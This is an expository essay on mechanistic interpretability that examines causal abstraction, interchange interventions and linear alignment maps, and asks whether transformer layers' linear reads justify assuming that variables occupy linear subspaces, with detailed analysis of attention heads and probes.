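# Linear readout by transformer layers as a reason for linear alignment maps

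## Causal abstraction and why the encoding of variables must be restricted

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Much of it tries to find out which algorithm a network uses to perform a task. Researchers look for the algorithm's intermediate quantities in the network's activations, the vectors it computes between input and output. They usually assume that each quantity occupies a linear subspace of an activation (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin). One defence of this assumption is based on the architecture of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Transformer layers begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, so on this view they cannot use information that a linear map cannot pick out. To judge this defence, we need to know the equations of a transformer and why interpretability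 research needs an assumption about encodings at all.

### The transformer and its linear reads

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of d numbers for each token. This vector, the residual stream, starts as a learned embedding of the token, and every layer adds something to it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write the update for the GPT-2 architecture in two steps, where h stands for the residual stream on entry to the layer:

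h′ = h + attn(LN(h))

h″ = h′ + mlp(LN(h′))

Attention (attn) moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. LN is layer normalization, which subtracts from a vector the mean m of its entries, divides by their standard deviation s, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned constants γ and β:

LN(h) = γ ⊙ (h − m)/s + β

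The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This architecture is called "pre-norm" because normalization comes before attention and the MLP. In some models, such as the Pythia family, attention and the MLP take the same h as input and work in parallel. In either version, the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that this sum is why researchers can split a transformer's computation into contributions from single components. The survey omits LN from its notation because, for one fixed input, LN is close to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) with a scalar rescaling. The equations here keep LN because the rescaling changes from input to input.

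An attention layer contains several heads. Each head multiplies the normalized vectors by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and so obtains for every token a query, a key and a value, each with far fewer than d entries. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the query's length, gives a score. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values with these weights. A further matrix, W_O, carries the result back into the residual stream. The MLP has the form

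mlp(x) = W_out g(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where g is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry alone, for instance ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer the unembedding matrix W_U converts the normalized residual stream into one score per token of the vocabulary, and a softmax makes these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Therefore, only the query, key, value, MLP input and unembedding matrices take input from the residual stream. Multiplying by one of them is a linear read, and the head, MLP layer or unembedding that performs it is a reading component. W_O and W_out only write to the residual stream.

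### Testing an algorithm by intervention

If a proposed algorithm produces the same outputs as a trained network, that is only weak evidence that the network uses it, because many algorithms compute the same function. Causal abstraction is a framework with a stricter test, in which changing one of the algorithm's intermediate quantities must have the same effect as making the matching change to the network's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the framework's general theory.

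The usual example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to study relational reasoning in children and animals. The input consists of four objects, and the correct answer is "true" when

(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4)

that is, when both pairs match or neither does. In the version of Sutter and colleagues each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network is a three-layer MLP with 16 units per layer that answers almost perfectly. They consider three algorithms. The first works out whether x1 equals x2 and whether x3 equals x4, then compares the two results. The second works out only the left equality as a separate step and does the rest at once. The third carries a copy of x1 forward and computes the answer directly from that copy and the other three objects. All three give the same answer on every input. They differ in their causal variables,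 the intermediate quantities on which the answer depends.

An interchange intervention, which uses a base input and a source input, can tell them apart. Suppose the base is (a, a, b, c), where only the left pair matches, and the source is (d, e, f, f), where only the right pair matches. The answer for each is "false". If the first algorithm runs on the base but takes the value of "x1 equals x2" from the source, both equalities are false, so they agree and the algorithm outputs "true". The experimenter makes the corresponding replacement in the network by running it on the base and overwriting the part of the activation that supposedly holds the left equality with its value from the source run. The intervention counts as a success if the network also switches to "true". This test is demanding because neither input produces "true" by itself, and copying the whole activation from the source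 would give "false".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such replacements after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Researchers measure it over many pairs of inputs, normally pairs they did not use to find the variable.

All this requires knowing which part of the activation holds the variable. The simplest proposal is a set of neurons, meaning individual entries of the activation vector. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network by hand for which this works. Two of its hidden neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), which are equal exactly when x1 equals x2, so the pair serves as the variable. Networks trained by gradient descent tend instead to spread a variable over many neurons that also help store other variables.

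A toy network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how replacing a single neuron can fail to replace a variable. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer is the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the first hidden neuron changes its value from −0.34 to 0.60. The second neuron stays at 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network outputs "false". Replacing the first input in the algorithm gives "true", because both inputs are then 1. The network also outputs "true" if the rotation is undone before the replacement and redone afterwards. This works because the first input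 is encoded along a direction that spans both neurons, and undoing the rotation makes it the first coordinate.

### Alignment maps and the linear swap

The alignment map is the function that re-describes an activation before the replacement. Sutter and colleagues allow it to be any invertible function φ from a layer's activation space to a space of the same dimension. Each causal variable has its own coordinates in the new space, and the remaining coordinates hold whatever the algorithm has no variable for. An interchange intervention applies φ to the base and source activations, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, and applies the inverse of φ to turn the result back into an ordinary activation. The network then continues from that activation.

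Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, restricts φ to an orthogonal matrix R, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The experimenter fixes the number k of coordinates for each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts R, with the network's weights held fixed, so that the network's outputs after interventions match the algorithm's predictions. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns k.

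For a single variable the whole procedure fits in one line. Let R_k be the k rows of R that belong to the variable, and let P be the product of the transpose of R_k with R_k. Rotating, copying k coordinates and rotating back gives

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

P is the orthogonal projection onto a k-dimensional subspace. h′ matches the source within that subspace and the base in every direction perpendicular to it. Two matrices R that pick out the same subspace have the same P and produce identical interventions, so DAS is in effect a search for a subspace. If the matrix is invertible but not orthogonal, the formula is the same but P is an oblique projection. It still satisfies P² = P, but the part of the activation that stays fixed need not be perpendicular to the part that changes. In both cases, the same matrix is used for every pair of inputs, and the change to the activation depends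 only on the difference between source and base.

With this method, Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% for the two-equality algorithm on the hierarchical equality task. They also tested the subspace for "x1 equals x2" and found that the network had computed the relation and stored it separately from the objects, rather than merely storing x1 and x2 side by side.

### What an unrestricted map can do

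Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear alignment map. A variable could lie on a curve, or in the distance of an activation from some point, and a nonlinear φ could straighten such an encoding out before the swap. It is natural, then, to allow every invertible function and let the data decide. Sutter and colleagues proved that this empties the test of content. Their Theorem 1 covers any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions:

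1. The set of possible inputs is countable. Finite strings of text qualify, and so do digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation exists from which the rest of the network gives that answer with strictly the highest probability.
4. The network is deep and wide enough for the algorithm to fit: each variable can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
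5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map for which all interchange interventions succeed, including interventions on several variables at once and ones that reuse values from earlier interventions. The algorithm then has an IIA of 100%, even if it has little to do with how the network works.

The assumptions are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding error, the second holds with probability one for a transformer with random initial weights. The third can fail when the final layer is too narrow for the vocabulary, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice. Strictly speaking, hierarchical equality violates the first because its inputs are real numbers, although a computer can represent only finitely many of them.

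The proof builds the map φ in two stages, using the fact that countably many inputs produce only countably many activations at a given layer, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. One can therefore choose φ so that each new coordinate, taken alone, has a different value for every activation that occurs. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input. The coordinate assigned to "x1 equals x2" determines whether x1 equals x2, but it also determines everything else about the input, as does the spare coordinate.

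The second stage deals with the descriptions that a swap produces, which contain one input's serial number in the variable's coordinate and another's in the remainder. No ordinary run produces such a mixture, so the first stage has left open where the inverse of φ should send it. In the example above, the mixture holds the number of (d, e, f, f) in the coordinate for the left equality and that of (a, a, b, c) elsewhere. These numbers determine the algorithm's answer, which is "true" because the left and right equalities are both false. The construction makes the inverse of φ send this mixture to an activation from which the network outputs "true". The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, and because the network is continuous, it also outputs "true" from every point in a small ball around that activation. The ball contains uncountably many points, enough to give each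 mixture its own target, which keeps the map invertible.

In this construction, φ carries out the algorithm. The network contributes only a distinct code for each input and, for each answer, activations that lead to it. Such a map can be highly discontinuous, and the theorem does not guarantee that it can be learned from data. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, however, flexible nonlinear maps reached high IIA even on networks with random weights. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the result with an older philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, even very simple physical systems implement every computation. A common reply was to require that the mapping also preserve causal structure. The theorem shows that this requirement is too weak on its own, since interchange interventions are causal tests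 and the constructed map passes all of them.

Linear maps block the construction. The projection P cannot store a lookup table of answers, and a single subspace has to give the right output for all pairs of inputs. A high IIA under a linear map is therefore evidence about the network, though it is fallible. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear alignment maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable under test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had earlier found a related problem in a language model that judged whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace for "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100%, but closer inspection showed that the subspace encoded the identities of the two words and did not represent the relation separately.

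The fact that linear maps avoid the trivial result is a poor reason to believe that networks encode their variables linearly, because other restrictions avoid it too. A stricter restriction would allow only sets of neurons, and a looser one would allow nonlinear functions up to some limit of complexity. If a network encoded a variable along a curve, a linear search could miss it, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network does not use the variable. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to think that the relevant features are linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave the class of admissible maps open and expect the right choice to depend on the system and the purpose of the explanation. They do mention one consideration about the mechanism itself, familiar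 from neuroscience, which is that a downstream system can easily read out information that a linear function can decode. In a transformer, we know the downstream systems exactly, including the matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in and W_U that they apply first. These matrices might supply the principled restriction that the definition of causal abstraction lacks.

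## The argument from linear readout and what follows from it

The claim that a transformer can use only what its matrices pick out draws mainly on two papers led by Anthropic researchers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that layers read from and write to only linearly. Layers can exchange different information through different subspaces, and whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer deletes it. The paper also noted that the stream has no preferred axes. Leaving normalization aside, one could rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behavior. This is a reason to look for variables in subspaces of the stream instead of in its individual entries.

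The following year Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked why networks seem to represent features as directions. They called a representation linear if the activation is a sum

x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …

where W_i is a fixed vector for feature i and x_i is the feature's current value. The features themselves may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. They expected networks to favour this format partly because neurons produce it naturally: a neuron that matches its input against a template fires more strongly the better the match. They also expected it to help networks generalize from limited data. Their remaining reason is the one that matters here. Linear representations make features "linearly accessible", so that a neuron in the next layer can select a feature and have it consistently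 excite or inhibit that neuron. If the feature had a nonlinear representation, the model could not do this "in a single step".

As a defence of linear alignment maps, the argument needs four premises:

1. The rest of the network receives information from a residual-stream activation only through reading components.
2. Every reading component begins with a linear read.
3. A linear read can isolate a variable only if the variable is linearly accessible, meaning that one linear function recovers it from the activation to a stated accuracy.
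4. A reading component can use a variable only if its linear read isolates it.

The conclusion is that a network can use only linearly accessible variables, so searching with linear alignment maps will miss nothing the network uses.

Elhage and colleagues drew a weaker conclusion in 2022. They granted that several layers together can retrieve information from a nonlinear representation, but thought such representations are generally inefficient. They also noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, since a nonlinear representation of familiar features may be a linear representation of more exotic ones. The stronger conclusion depends on premise 4. The first two premises describe the architecture, and the third is close to a definition, but nothing in the architecture requires a component to isolate a variable in its first operation in order to use it.

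### What linear probes measure

The standard tool for measuring linear accessibility is the linear probe, from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe is a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), trained on the activations h of one layer while the network stays fixed. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, probes for image class had an error rate of 94% after the first residual block and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The rate fell at almost every block in between.

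By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, later blocks can only preserve or lose information about the image. But a simple classifier can extract the class more easily as depth increases. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of bytes that holds even more information, but from which a person could not recognize the lion quickly.

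These results support the readout argument most clearly at the last layer. The network's own final step is a linear classifier, so training pushes the last layer's activations to become linearly separable by class. Alain and Bengio regard any linear separability in earlier layers as a by-product. The first block even looks like a counterexample to the argument, because the rest of the network works out the class from activations on which a linear probe fails 94% of the time. (The probes saw each channel only after pooling over the area of the image, which may account for some of the failure.)

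A defender can reply that the class is not yet a variable at that depth. Perhaps the first block computes edges and textures, which are linearly accessible, and later blocks compute the class from them. This is reasonable, but it implies that a sequence of layers can extract something that no single linear function recovers. Layers that can compute a new variable might also decode an old one that an earlier layer stored nonlinearly. The defender therefore needs a further reason why trained networks would not store variables nonlinearly.

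### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists made much the same inference about brains. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain that if a linear decoder can recover some information from a pattern of neural activity, then a single downstream neuron with input from enough of the pattern could recover it too. Neuroscientists call such information "explicit", and Kriegeskorte and Douglas cite a 2011 article by Kriegeskorte, among others, for this usage. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the same article when they discuss why linear maps might be a sensible choice in causal abstraction.

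Kriegeskorte and Douglas mention that single neurons could implement forms of readout other than linear decoding, such as radial basis functions, which respond to how close an entire pattern is to a stored one. Neurons in a transformer's MLP cannot do this, because each receives only one weighted sum. In this respect, the argument from linear readout is stronger for transformers than for brains.

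They also warn that a successful decoder may show very little. A linear decoder can tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog using retinal activity, even though the retina's patterns for cats in general and dogs in general are entangled. To find out whether a brain region separates the two categories, experimenters have to train the decoder on some cats and dogs and test it on others. The same holds for probes on neural networks, where a variable is linearly accessible only relative to a set of inputs and a level of accuracy.

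Philosophers have also criticized the inference on other grounds. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that if experimenters can decode information from patterns of activity, this is good evidence that the patterns represent the information. The dictum depends on linear classifiers being similar enough to the brain's own decoding to stand in for it. They object that a classifier can exploit information in a region even if nothing downstream uses it. Probes alone are open to this objection, but interchange interventions largely avoid it because they test whether changing the supposed variable changes the network's output.

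In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) question whether linearity is the right limit to place on maps between features and brain activity. One common argument they list for linear maps is that they approximate readout by a downstream area. They conclude that linearity does not correspond neatly to biological plausibility, predictive accuracy or interpretability. How flexible a map should be depends on the research question. A very flexible map is suitable for testing only whether the visual cortex contains information about an imagined scene. But a researcher who wants to know whether an early or a late layer of an artificial network better predicts brain activity has to limit the map's power, because a flexible map could compute the late layer's features from the early layer's and erase the difference. They recommend estimating a map's complexity instead of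 classifying it as linear or nonlinear.

Much of this dispute persists because nobody knows how downstream brain circuits decode their input. *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* (2014) notes that decoding may involve many layers of processing, and that modellers favour readouts with one or two layers because neurons' known properties are enough to implement them. With a transformer, we have the weights and can work out what the linear first step implies.

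### Three conclusions from one equation

Let h be the residual stream of one token after some layer, and keep the other tokens' activations at that layer fixed. Now stack all the matrices that read from this token's stream later on, from the next layer's query, key and value matrices to the unembedding, into one tall matrix W. If we leave out normalization, the rest of the network computes

F(h) = G(Wh)

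for some function G that includes everything after the reads. The equation holds for later layers as well as the next one. Suppose the next component reads W_1 h and adds an update u to the stream. The component after it reads W_2(h + u), which equals W_2 h + W_2 u, and u depends on h only through W_1 h. Repeating this step up to the unembedding shows that Wh contains everything about h that can affect the output.

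Three different conclusions are easy to confuse at this point:

(a) Directions that every read sends to zero have no effect on the output.

(b) A single MLP neuron responds to only one projection of the activation.

(c) The network can use only linearly accessible variables.

Conclusion (a) holds because if Wv = 0, then F(h + v) = G(Wh + Wv) = G(Wh) = F(h). Layer normalization creates an exception, because adding v can change the standard deviation it divides by. Apart from that, an experimenter can ignore any direction v with Wv = 0.

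In practice this rules out little. A single attention head reads comparatively few dimensions, often 64 or 128, from a stream that has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so any one head is unaffected by most of the stream's dimensions. But an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021. Its input matrix W_in can therefore have rank d, in which case the only vector it sends to zero is the zero vector. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* uses this point to criticize the phrase "linear read". The note accepts that an MLP ignores everything outside the span of its reading matrix, but points out that at full rank nothing lies outside the span. A full-rank matrix may still shrink some directions far more than others, which makes them less influential without removing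 their effect entirely.

Conclusion (b) also follows. Neuron i of an MLP computes g(w_i · h + b_i), where w_i is the i-th row of W_in. Moving h in any direction perpendicular to w_i does not change the neuron's value. A ReLU neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary (a hyperplane) and inactive on the other. It can therefore be active exactly when a yes-or-no variable is true only if a hyperplane separates the true cases from the false ones. Elhage and colleagues claimed this in 2022 about a neuron that selects a feature, and the claim is correct for a single neuron.

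Conclusion (c) does not follow. Suppose that W is injective, meaning that different activations always give different values of Wh. Then the matrix

W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

undoes W, because W⁺Wh = h for every h. Take any function f of the activation, however nonlinear, and let G first apply W⁺ and then f. The result is G(Wh) = f(h). A linear first step with an injective matrix therefore excludes no function whatsoever. If W is not injective, it excludes functions that vary along the directions it sends to zero, which is conclusion (a) again. The remaining functions may still be as nonlinear as one likes.

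Any further limit has to come from G, and a real network cannot implement every G in its remaining layers. But a single MLP layer can do more than a single neuron. In the hand-built network of Geiger, Harding and Icard, the neurons ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) each depend only on the projection x1 − x2, and each outputs zero for all equal pairs and half of the unequal ones. W_out can add their outputs and write the sum, |x1 − x2|, to the stream. This sum is zero only when x1 equals x2, whereas no linear function of x1 and x2 can distinguish equal pairs from unequal ones. Pairs of neurons can compute the exclusive or of two bits in a similar way. The phrase "in a single step" is therefore accurate only if a step means one neuron rather than one layer.

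At the end of the network G really is simple, because only a softmax comes after the unembedding. If u_a and u_b are the rows of W_U for tokens a and b, p_a and p_b are the probabilities of these tokens, and h now stands for the normalized residual stream, then

log(p_a / p_b) = (u_a − u_b) · h

The log-odds between two tokens are a linear function of the activation. Victor Veitch's talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* discusses how, under a suitable formal definition of a concept, the direction that represents the concept among the output words also works as a linear probe on the model's final representation of the prompt. So something like (c) holds for the last read, at least for variables that concern the choice between two tokens. It holds because so little computation follows that read. The matrix W_U is no more restrictive than those discussed earlier, since it usually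 has many more rows than columns and can easily be injective.

Hewitt argues that the additive structure of the residual stream cannot rescue (c) for the earlier layers. Any late activation is the sum of the earlier layers' contributions. But if a vector v is added at one layer, all later layers respond nonlinearly and change their contributions, so the late activation is not simply the old one plus v, or plus some simple function of v. A network with no residual connections also fits this formal description, with a weight of one on the latest layer's output and zero on all the others. Hewitt allows that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that exploit the additive flow of information, but that would be a fact about learning, so the evidence has to come from trained models. Hewitt advises researchers to defend linear methods by their results alone.

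### Variables that lie in a subspace without being linearly accessible

The failure of (c) is less of a problem for linear alignment maps than it might seem, because these maps require less than linear accessibility. An experimenter can perform an interchange intervention without reading off the variable's value, as long as some set of linear coordinates contains the variable and the experimenter can replace them. Let R_k h be the k coordinates that a linear alignment map assigns to a variable. The variable lies in the corresponding subspace if its value is f(R_k h) for some function f, which may be nonlinear. It is linearly accessible only if some linear f gives its value to the stated accuracy.

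An angle on a circle shows the difference. Suppose a network stores an angle θ in two perpendicular directions e1 and e2 of length one:

h = cos θ · e1 + sin θ · e2 + r

where r holds everything else and is perpendicular to both. A linear alignment map with k = 2 can assign the plane of e1 and e2 to θ. Swapping the plane's two coordinates gives an activation with the source's angle and the base's r, exactly as if the network had computed a different angle. This works whatever the later layers do with θ.

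However, no linear function recovers θ. Every linear function of the plane's coordinates has the form A cos(θ − c), which takes each value between its extremes twice as θ goes round the circle. If all angles between −π and π are equally likely, the best linear prediction of θ is 2 sin θ. It accounts for about 61% of the variance (6/π²) and gives the same estimate of roughly 20 degrees whether the true angle is 10 degrees or 170. An experimenter using a linear probe might conclude that the network represents the angle only crudely. Trained language models do contain circular features, so this case arises in practice.

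A single neuron can still distinguish some sets of points on the circle. If the twelve hours of a clock are equally spaced around it, a threshold on one projection can pick out a single hour or any run of neighbouring hours, such as one o'clock to five o'clock. It cannot pick out the odd hours, so the network would need several neurons for that. This means that "odd" is not linearly accessible, unlike "between one and five", even though both are functions of the same two coordinates and both change correctly when an experimenter swaps the plane.

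The 2022 definition of a linear representation obscured this distinction by assuming that each feature has one direction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the definition, said it had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second claim more important, and takes it to mean that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to the scale of its vector. A circle can satisfy both conditions. Olah mentions a possible third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but is not confident that it belongs in the definition. This condition follows from the other two for well-separated one-dimensional features. It may not follow for features with more dimensions, because nearby points on a circle have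 nearly parallel vectors, which are hard to tell apart with a linear readout.

Linear accessibility does not guarantee that the usual orthogonal swap will leave other variables unchanged. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder with two inputs, one carrying a signal plus noise and the other carrying only the same kind of noise. The decoder gives the second input a large negative weight to cancel the noise. In the simplest version, the activation is h = (v + n, n), and subtracting the second entry from the first recovers v. Let v and n both be 0 in the base, and let v be 2 in the source. An orthogonal swap along the direction (1, −1) produces the activation (1, −1). The difference between the entries is now 2, as intended, but n has changed from 0 to −1. If the network also uses n, the intervention has disturbed a second variable. An invertible matrix that is not orthogonal avoids this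 problem by reading along (1, −1) and writing along (1, 0), which gives (2, 0).

Finding a variable in a subspace also shows little if the subspace is large. Every variable lies in the full d-dimensional space, and swapping all of it just replaces the base with the source. The entailment subspace of Geiger, Wu and colleagues passed its test for a similar reason. It held the identities of the two words, which determine whether one entails the other. A linear alignment map isolates a variable only if its subspace contains that variable and excludes the algorithm's other variables.

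For some encodings, no linear map can separate the causal variables. Suppose a network stores an angle θ and a strength ρ in the same plane, as the point ρ(cos θ, sin θ), and the algorithm treats them as two causal variables. A linear swap of θ alone would have to be able to move any point to any other point at the same distance from the origin. The differences between such points run in every direction of the plane, so the subspace for θ has to be the whole plane, and swapping it also replaces ρ. Converting to polar coordinates separates the two variables, but that map is nonlinear. The encoding is still a linear representation by Olah's criteria, with ρ as the intensity of a two-dimensional feature.

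## What attention heads can read

What a component computes after its linear read determines whether it can use a variable that is not linearly accessible. We can work this out fairly exactly for an attention head, because apart from one softmax, a head only multiplies and adds.

### One head, step by step

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 layers with 12 heads each. Every head works in 768/12 = 64 dimensions. Let x_i be the normalized residual stream of token i. The head's three linear reads are

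q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

where each matrix has 64 rows and 768 columns. (GPT-2 also adds a constant vector to each result, which these equations omit.) The score between token i, which receives information, and token j, which supplies it, is

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √64 = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / 8

This expression is bilinear. It is linear in x_i if x_j stays fixed, and linear in x_j if x_i stays fixed, but it multiplies entries of one vector by entries of the other. The softmax then gives the weights

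a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

where m runs over token i and all earlier tokens, and the head adds to the stream of token i the vector

o_i = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j

If we hold the weights a_ij fixed, o_i is a linear function of the activations. Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that one can separately study which tokens a head moves information from and what information it moves. The first depends on W_QᵀW_K and the second on W_O W_V. They suggest running a model once to record all attention weights and then again with these weights frozen. If the model has no MLP layers and we ignore normalization, the second run computes a linear function of the tokens.

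The same separation limits what one head can do. Token i affects how much it receives from token j, but not which part of x_j it receives. If a head in a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in trained heads.

### One head's subspace and a whole layer's

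W_Q, W_K and W_V each have only 64 rows, so each sends a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero. Together they have 192 rows, so at least 576 of the 768 dimensions of a token's normalized stream have no effect on this head.

The matrices of one head can read different things. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weight matrices into small parts and describes an attention layer that handles angle brackets. Parts of the key matrix respond to opening brackets and similar delimiters. Parts of the query matrix seem to respond to information about a closing bracket that an earlier attention layer has brought to the token's position and that the token itself does not contain.

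Together, the heads of a layer can read more directions than any one head can. Stacking the value matrices of all 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer gives a 768 × 768 matrix. Almost all square matrices are invertible, and if this one is, every direction of the residual stream affects the values of at least one head. Adding the query and key matrices brings the total to 2,304 rows. In many newer models, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so the values in a single layer may miss some directions, but the queries can still cover them all.

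The value path also lets a head copy a variable that is not linearly accessible. Suppose W_V and W_O carry a subspace of up to 64 dimensions without loss. If the head gives nearly all its weight to one token, it copies the contents of this subspace into another token's stream without needing to decode them, however an earlier layer encoded them. For example, an angle stored on a circle arrives as an angle on a possibly distorted circle, although no linear function recovers the angle at either end.

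Representing a variable as a point on a circle works less well when the head spreads its weight over several tokens. Averaging the points for 10 degrees and 170 degrees gives a point in the direction of 90 degrees, at about a sixth of the original distance from the center, which corresponds to neither angle. If the variable were the length of a vector in a fixed direction, the head would output the average of the two values, which a later layer can often use. Heads that mix many tokens therefore give some reason to expect linear representations, but only because these are more convenient, and other representations remain possible.

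### Scores multiply two linear reads

Suppose token i holds a number a and token j holds a number b, each either 1 or −1. If one row of W_Q reads a and the corresponding row of W_K reads b, the attention score includes a term proportional to ab. This term is positive when the numbers are equal and negative when they differ. No linear function of a and b separates these two cases, so the score computes something that linear readout cannot, even before the softmax.

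For a fixed query, however, the score is still linear in the supplying token's vector x_j. It equals (W_Kᵀq_i / 8) · x_j, the projection of x_j onto a direction that the query determines. Each query thus acts as a linear probe on the other tokens, and the directions of all these probes lie in the same 64-dimensional subspace. Because the direction can change with the query, a head can do more than a single fixed probe. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention that if tokens store their positions as angles, a head can pick out the token at any chosen distance.

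A token can also attend to itself, in which case x_i and x_j are the same vector and the score becomes x_iᵀW_QᵀW_K x_i / 8, a quadratic function of a single activation. If this activation stores two bits a and b, again coded as 1 and −1, the score can contain the term ab. If the only alternative is another token whose score is always zero, the head attends mostly to the token itself when the bits agree and mostly to the other token when they differ. One head can therefore write the exclusive or of two bits into the stream, while an MLP layer needs a pair of neurons to do the same.

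O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, worked out what these quadratic functions look like. Every product of two reads is a difference of two squares:

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

A token's score with itself is a sum of 64 such products, so it consists of 64 squares with a positive sign and 64 with a negative sign, provided that the rows of W_Q and W_K are linearly independent. In O'Desky's terms, the symmetric part of W_QᵀW_K has 64 positive eigenvalues, 64 negative ones and 640 that are zero. (The antisymmetric part cancels when a token attends to itself.) O'Desky checked 9,512 heads in fourteen language models, including all 144 in GPT-2, and found this even split in every one. A head's query and key subspaces therefore have no direction in common, and a token's score with itself depends on exactly 128 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

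How a model encodes token order makes little difference to what an attention head can read. Rotary position embedding, which many recent models use, rotates queries relative to keys by an amount that depends on the distance between the tokens, so each distance has its own bilinear form. ALiBi lowers the attention score by an amount that grows with distance. Both methods change what the head computes from the subspaces it reads, but they don't change which subspaces those are.

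The readout argument is therefore strong for a single head. The head depends on each token through at most 192 linear coordinates and can pass on at most 64 of them, so an experimenter who studies only this head can ignore all other directions. The argument is weak for all the heads of a layer together, because their subspaces can cover the whole residual stream. It is also weak for the attention scores, which can depend on a relation between two reads that neither read contains. Much work on circuits leaves out the scores. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) observes that earlier methods for tracing features from layer to layer treated attention as a constant, which leaves only the linear part of a head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also explains the attention patterns, using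 interactions between features.

### A probe in the form of the component

If a head can access more than linear functions of its input, a linear probe is the wrong tool for measuring that access. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) drew this conclusion for probes in general in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, where they distinguish their principle from three older ones. The first, which follows Alain and Bengio, is to use linear probes. The second is to use a probe powerful enough to extract everything a representation contains. But a model like BERT, an early language model from Google, preserves the whole sentence in its activations, so such a probe would find about the same information in every layer. The third is to use the simplest probe that performs well, in order to measure how easy the information is to extract. None of these choices depends on what the network itself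 can do with the information at that layer.

Under the architectural bottleneck principle, a probe should measure how much information a given component could use, so it should have the same architecture as that component. The probe for the last layer is therefore linear, in agreement with Alain and Bengio, and the probe for an attention head is a bilinear score followed by a softmax. One could restrict alignment maps by the same principle.

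To express the result in bits, Pimentel and colleagues use V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let R be a representation, A the variable of interest, and V a set of functions that turn a value of R into probabilities for the values of A. H_V(A | R) is the lowest average of −log q(A | R) that any function q in V can reach. H_V(A) is the lowest average if the functions have to predict A without R. The V-information is the difference:

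I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R)

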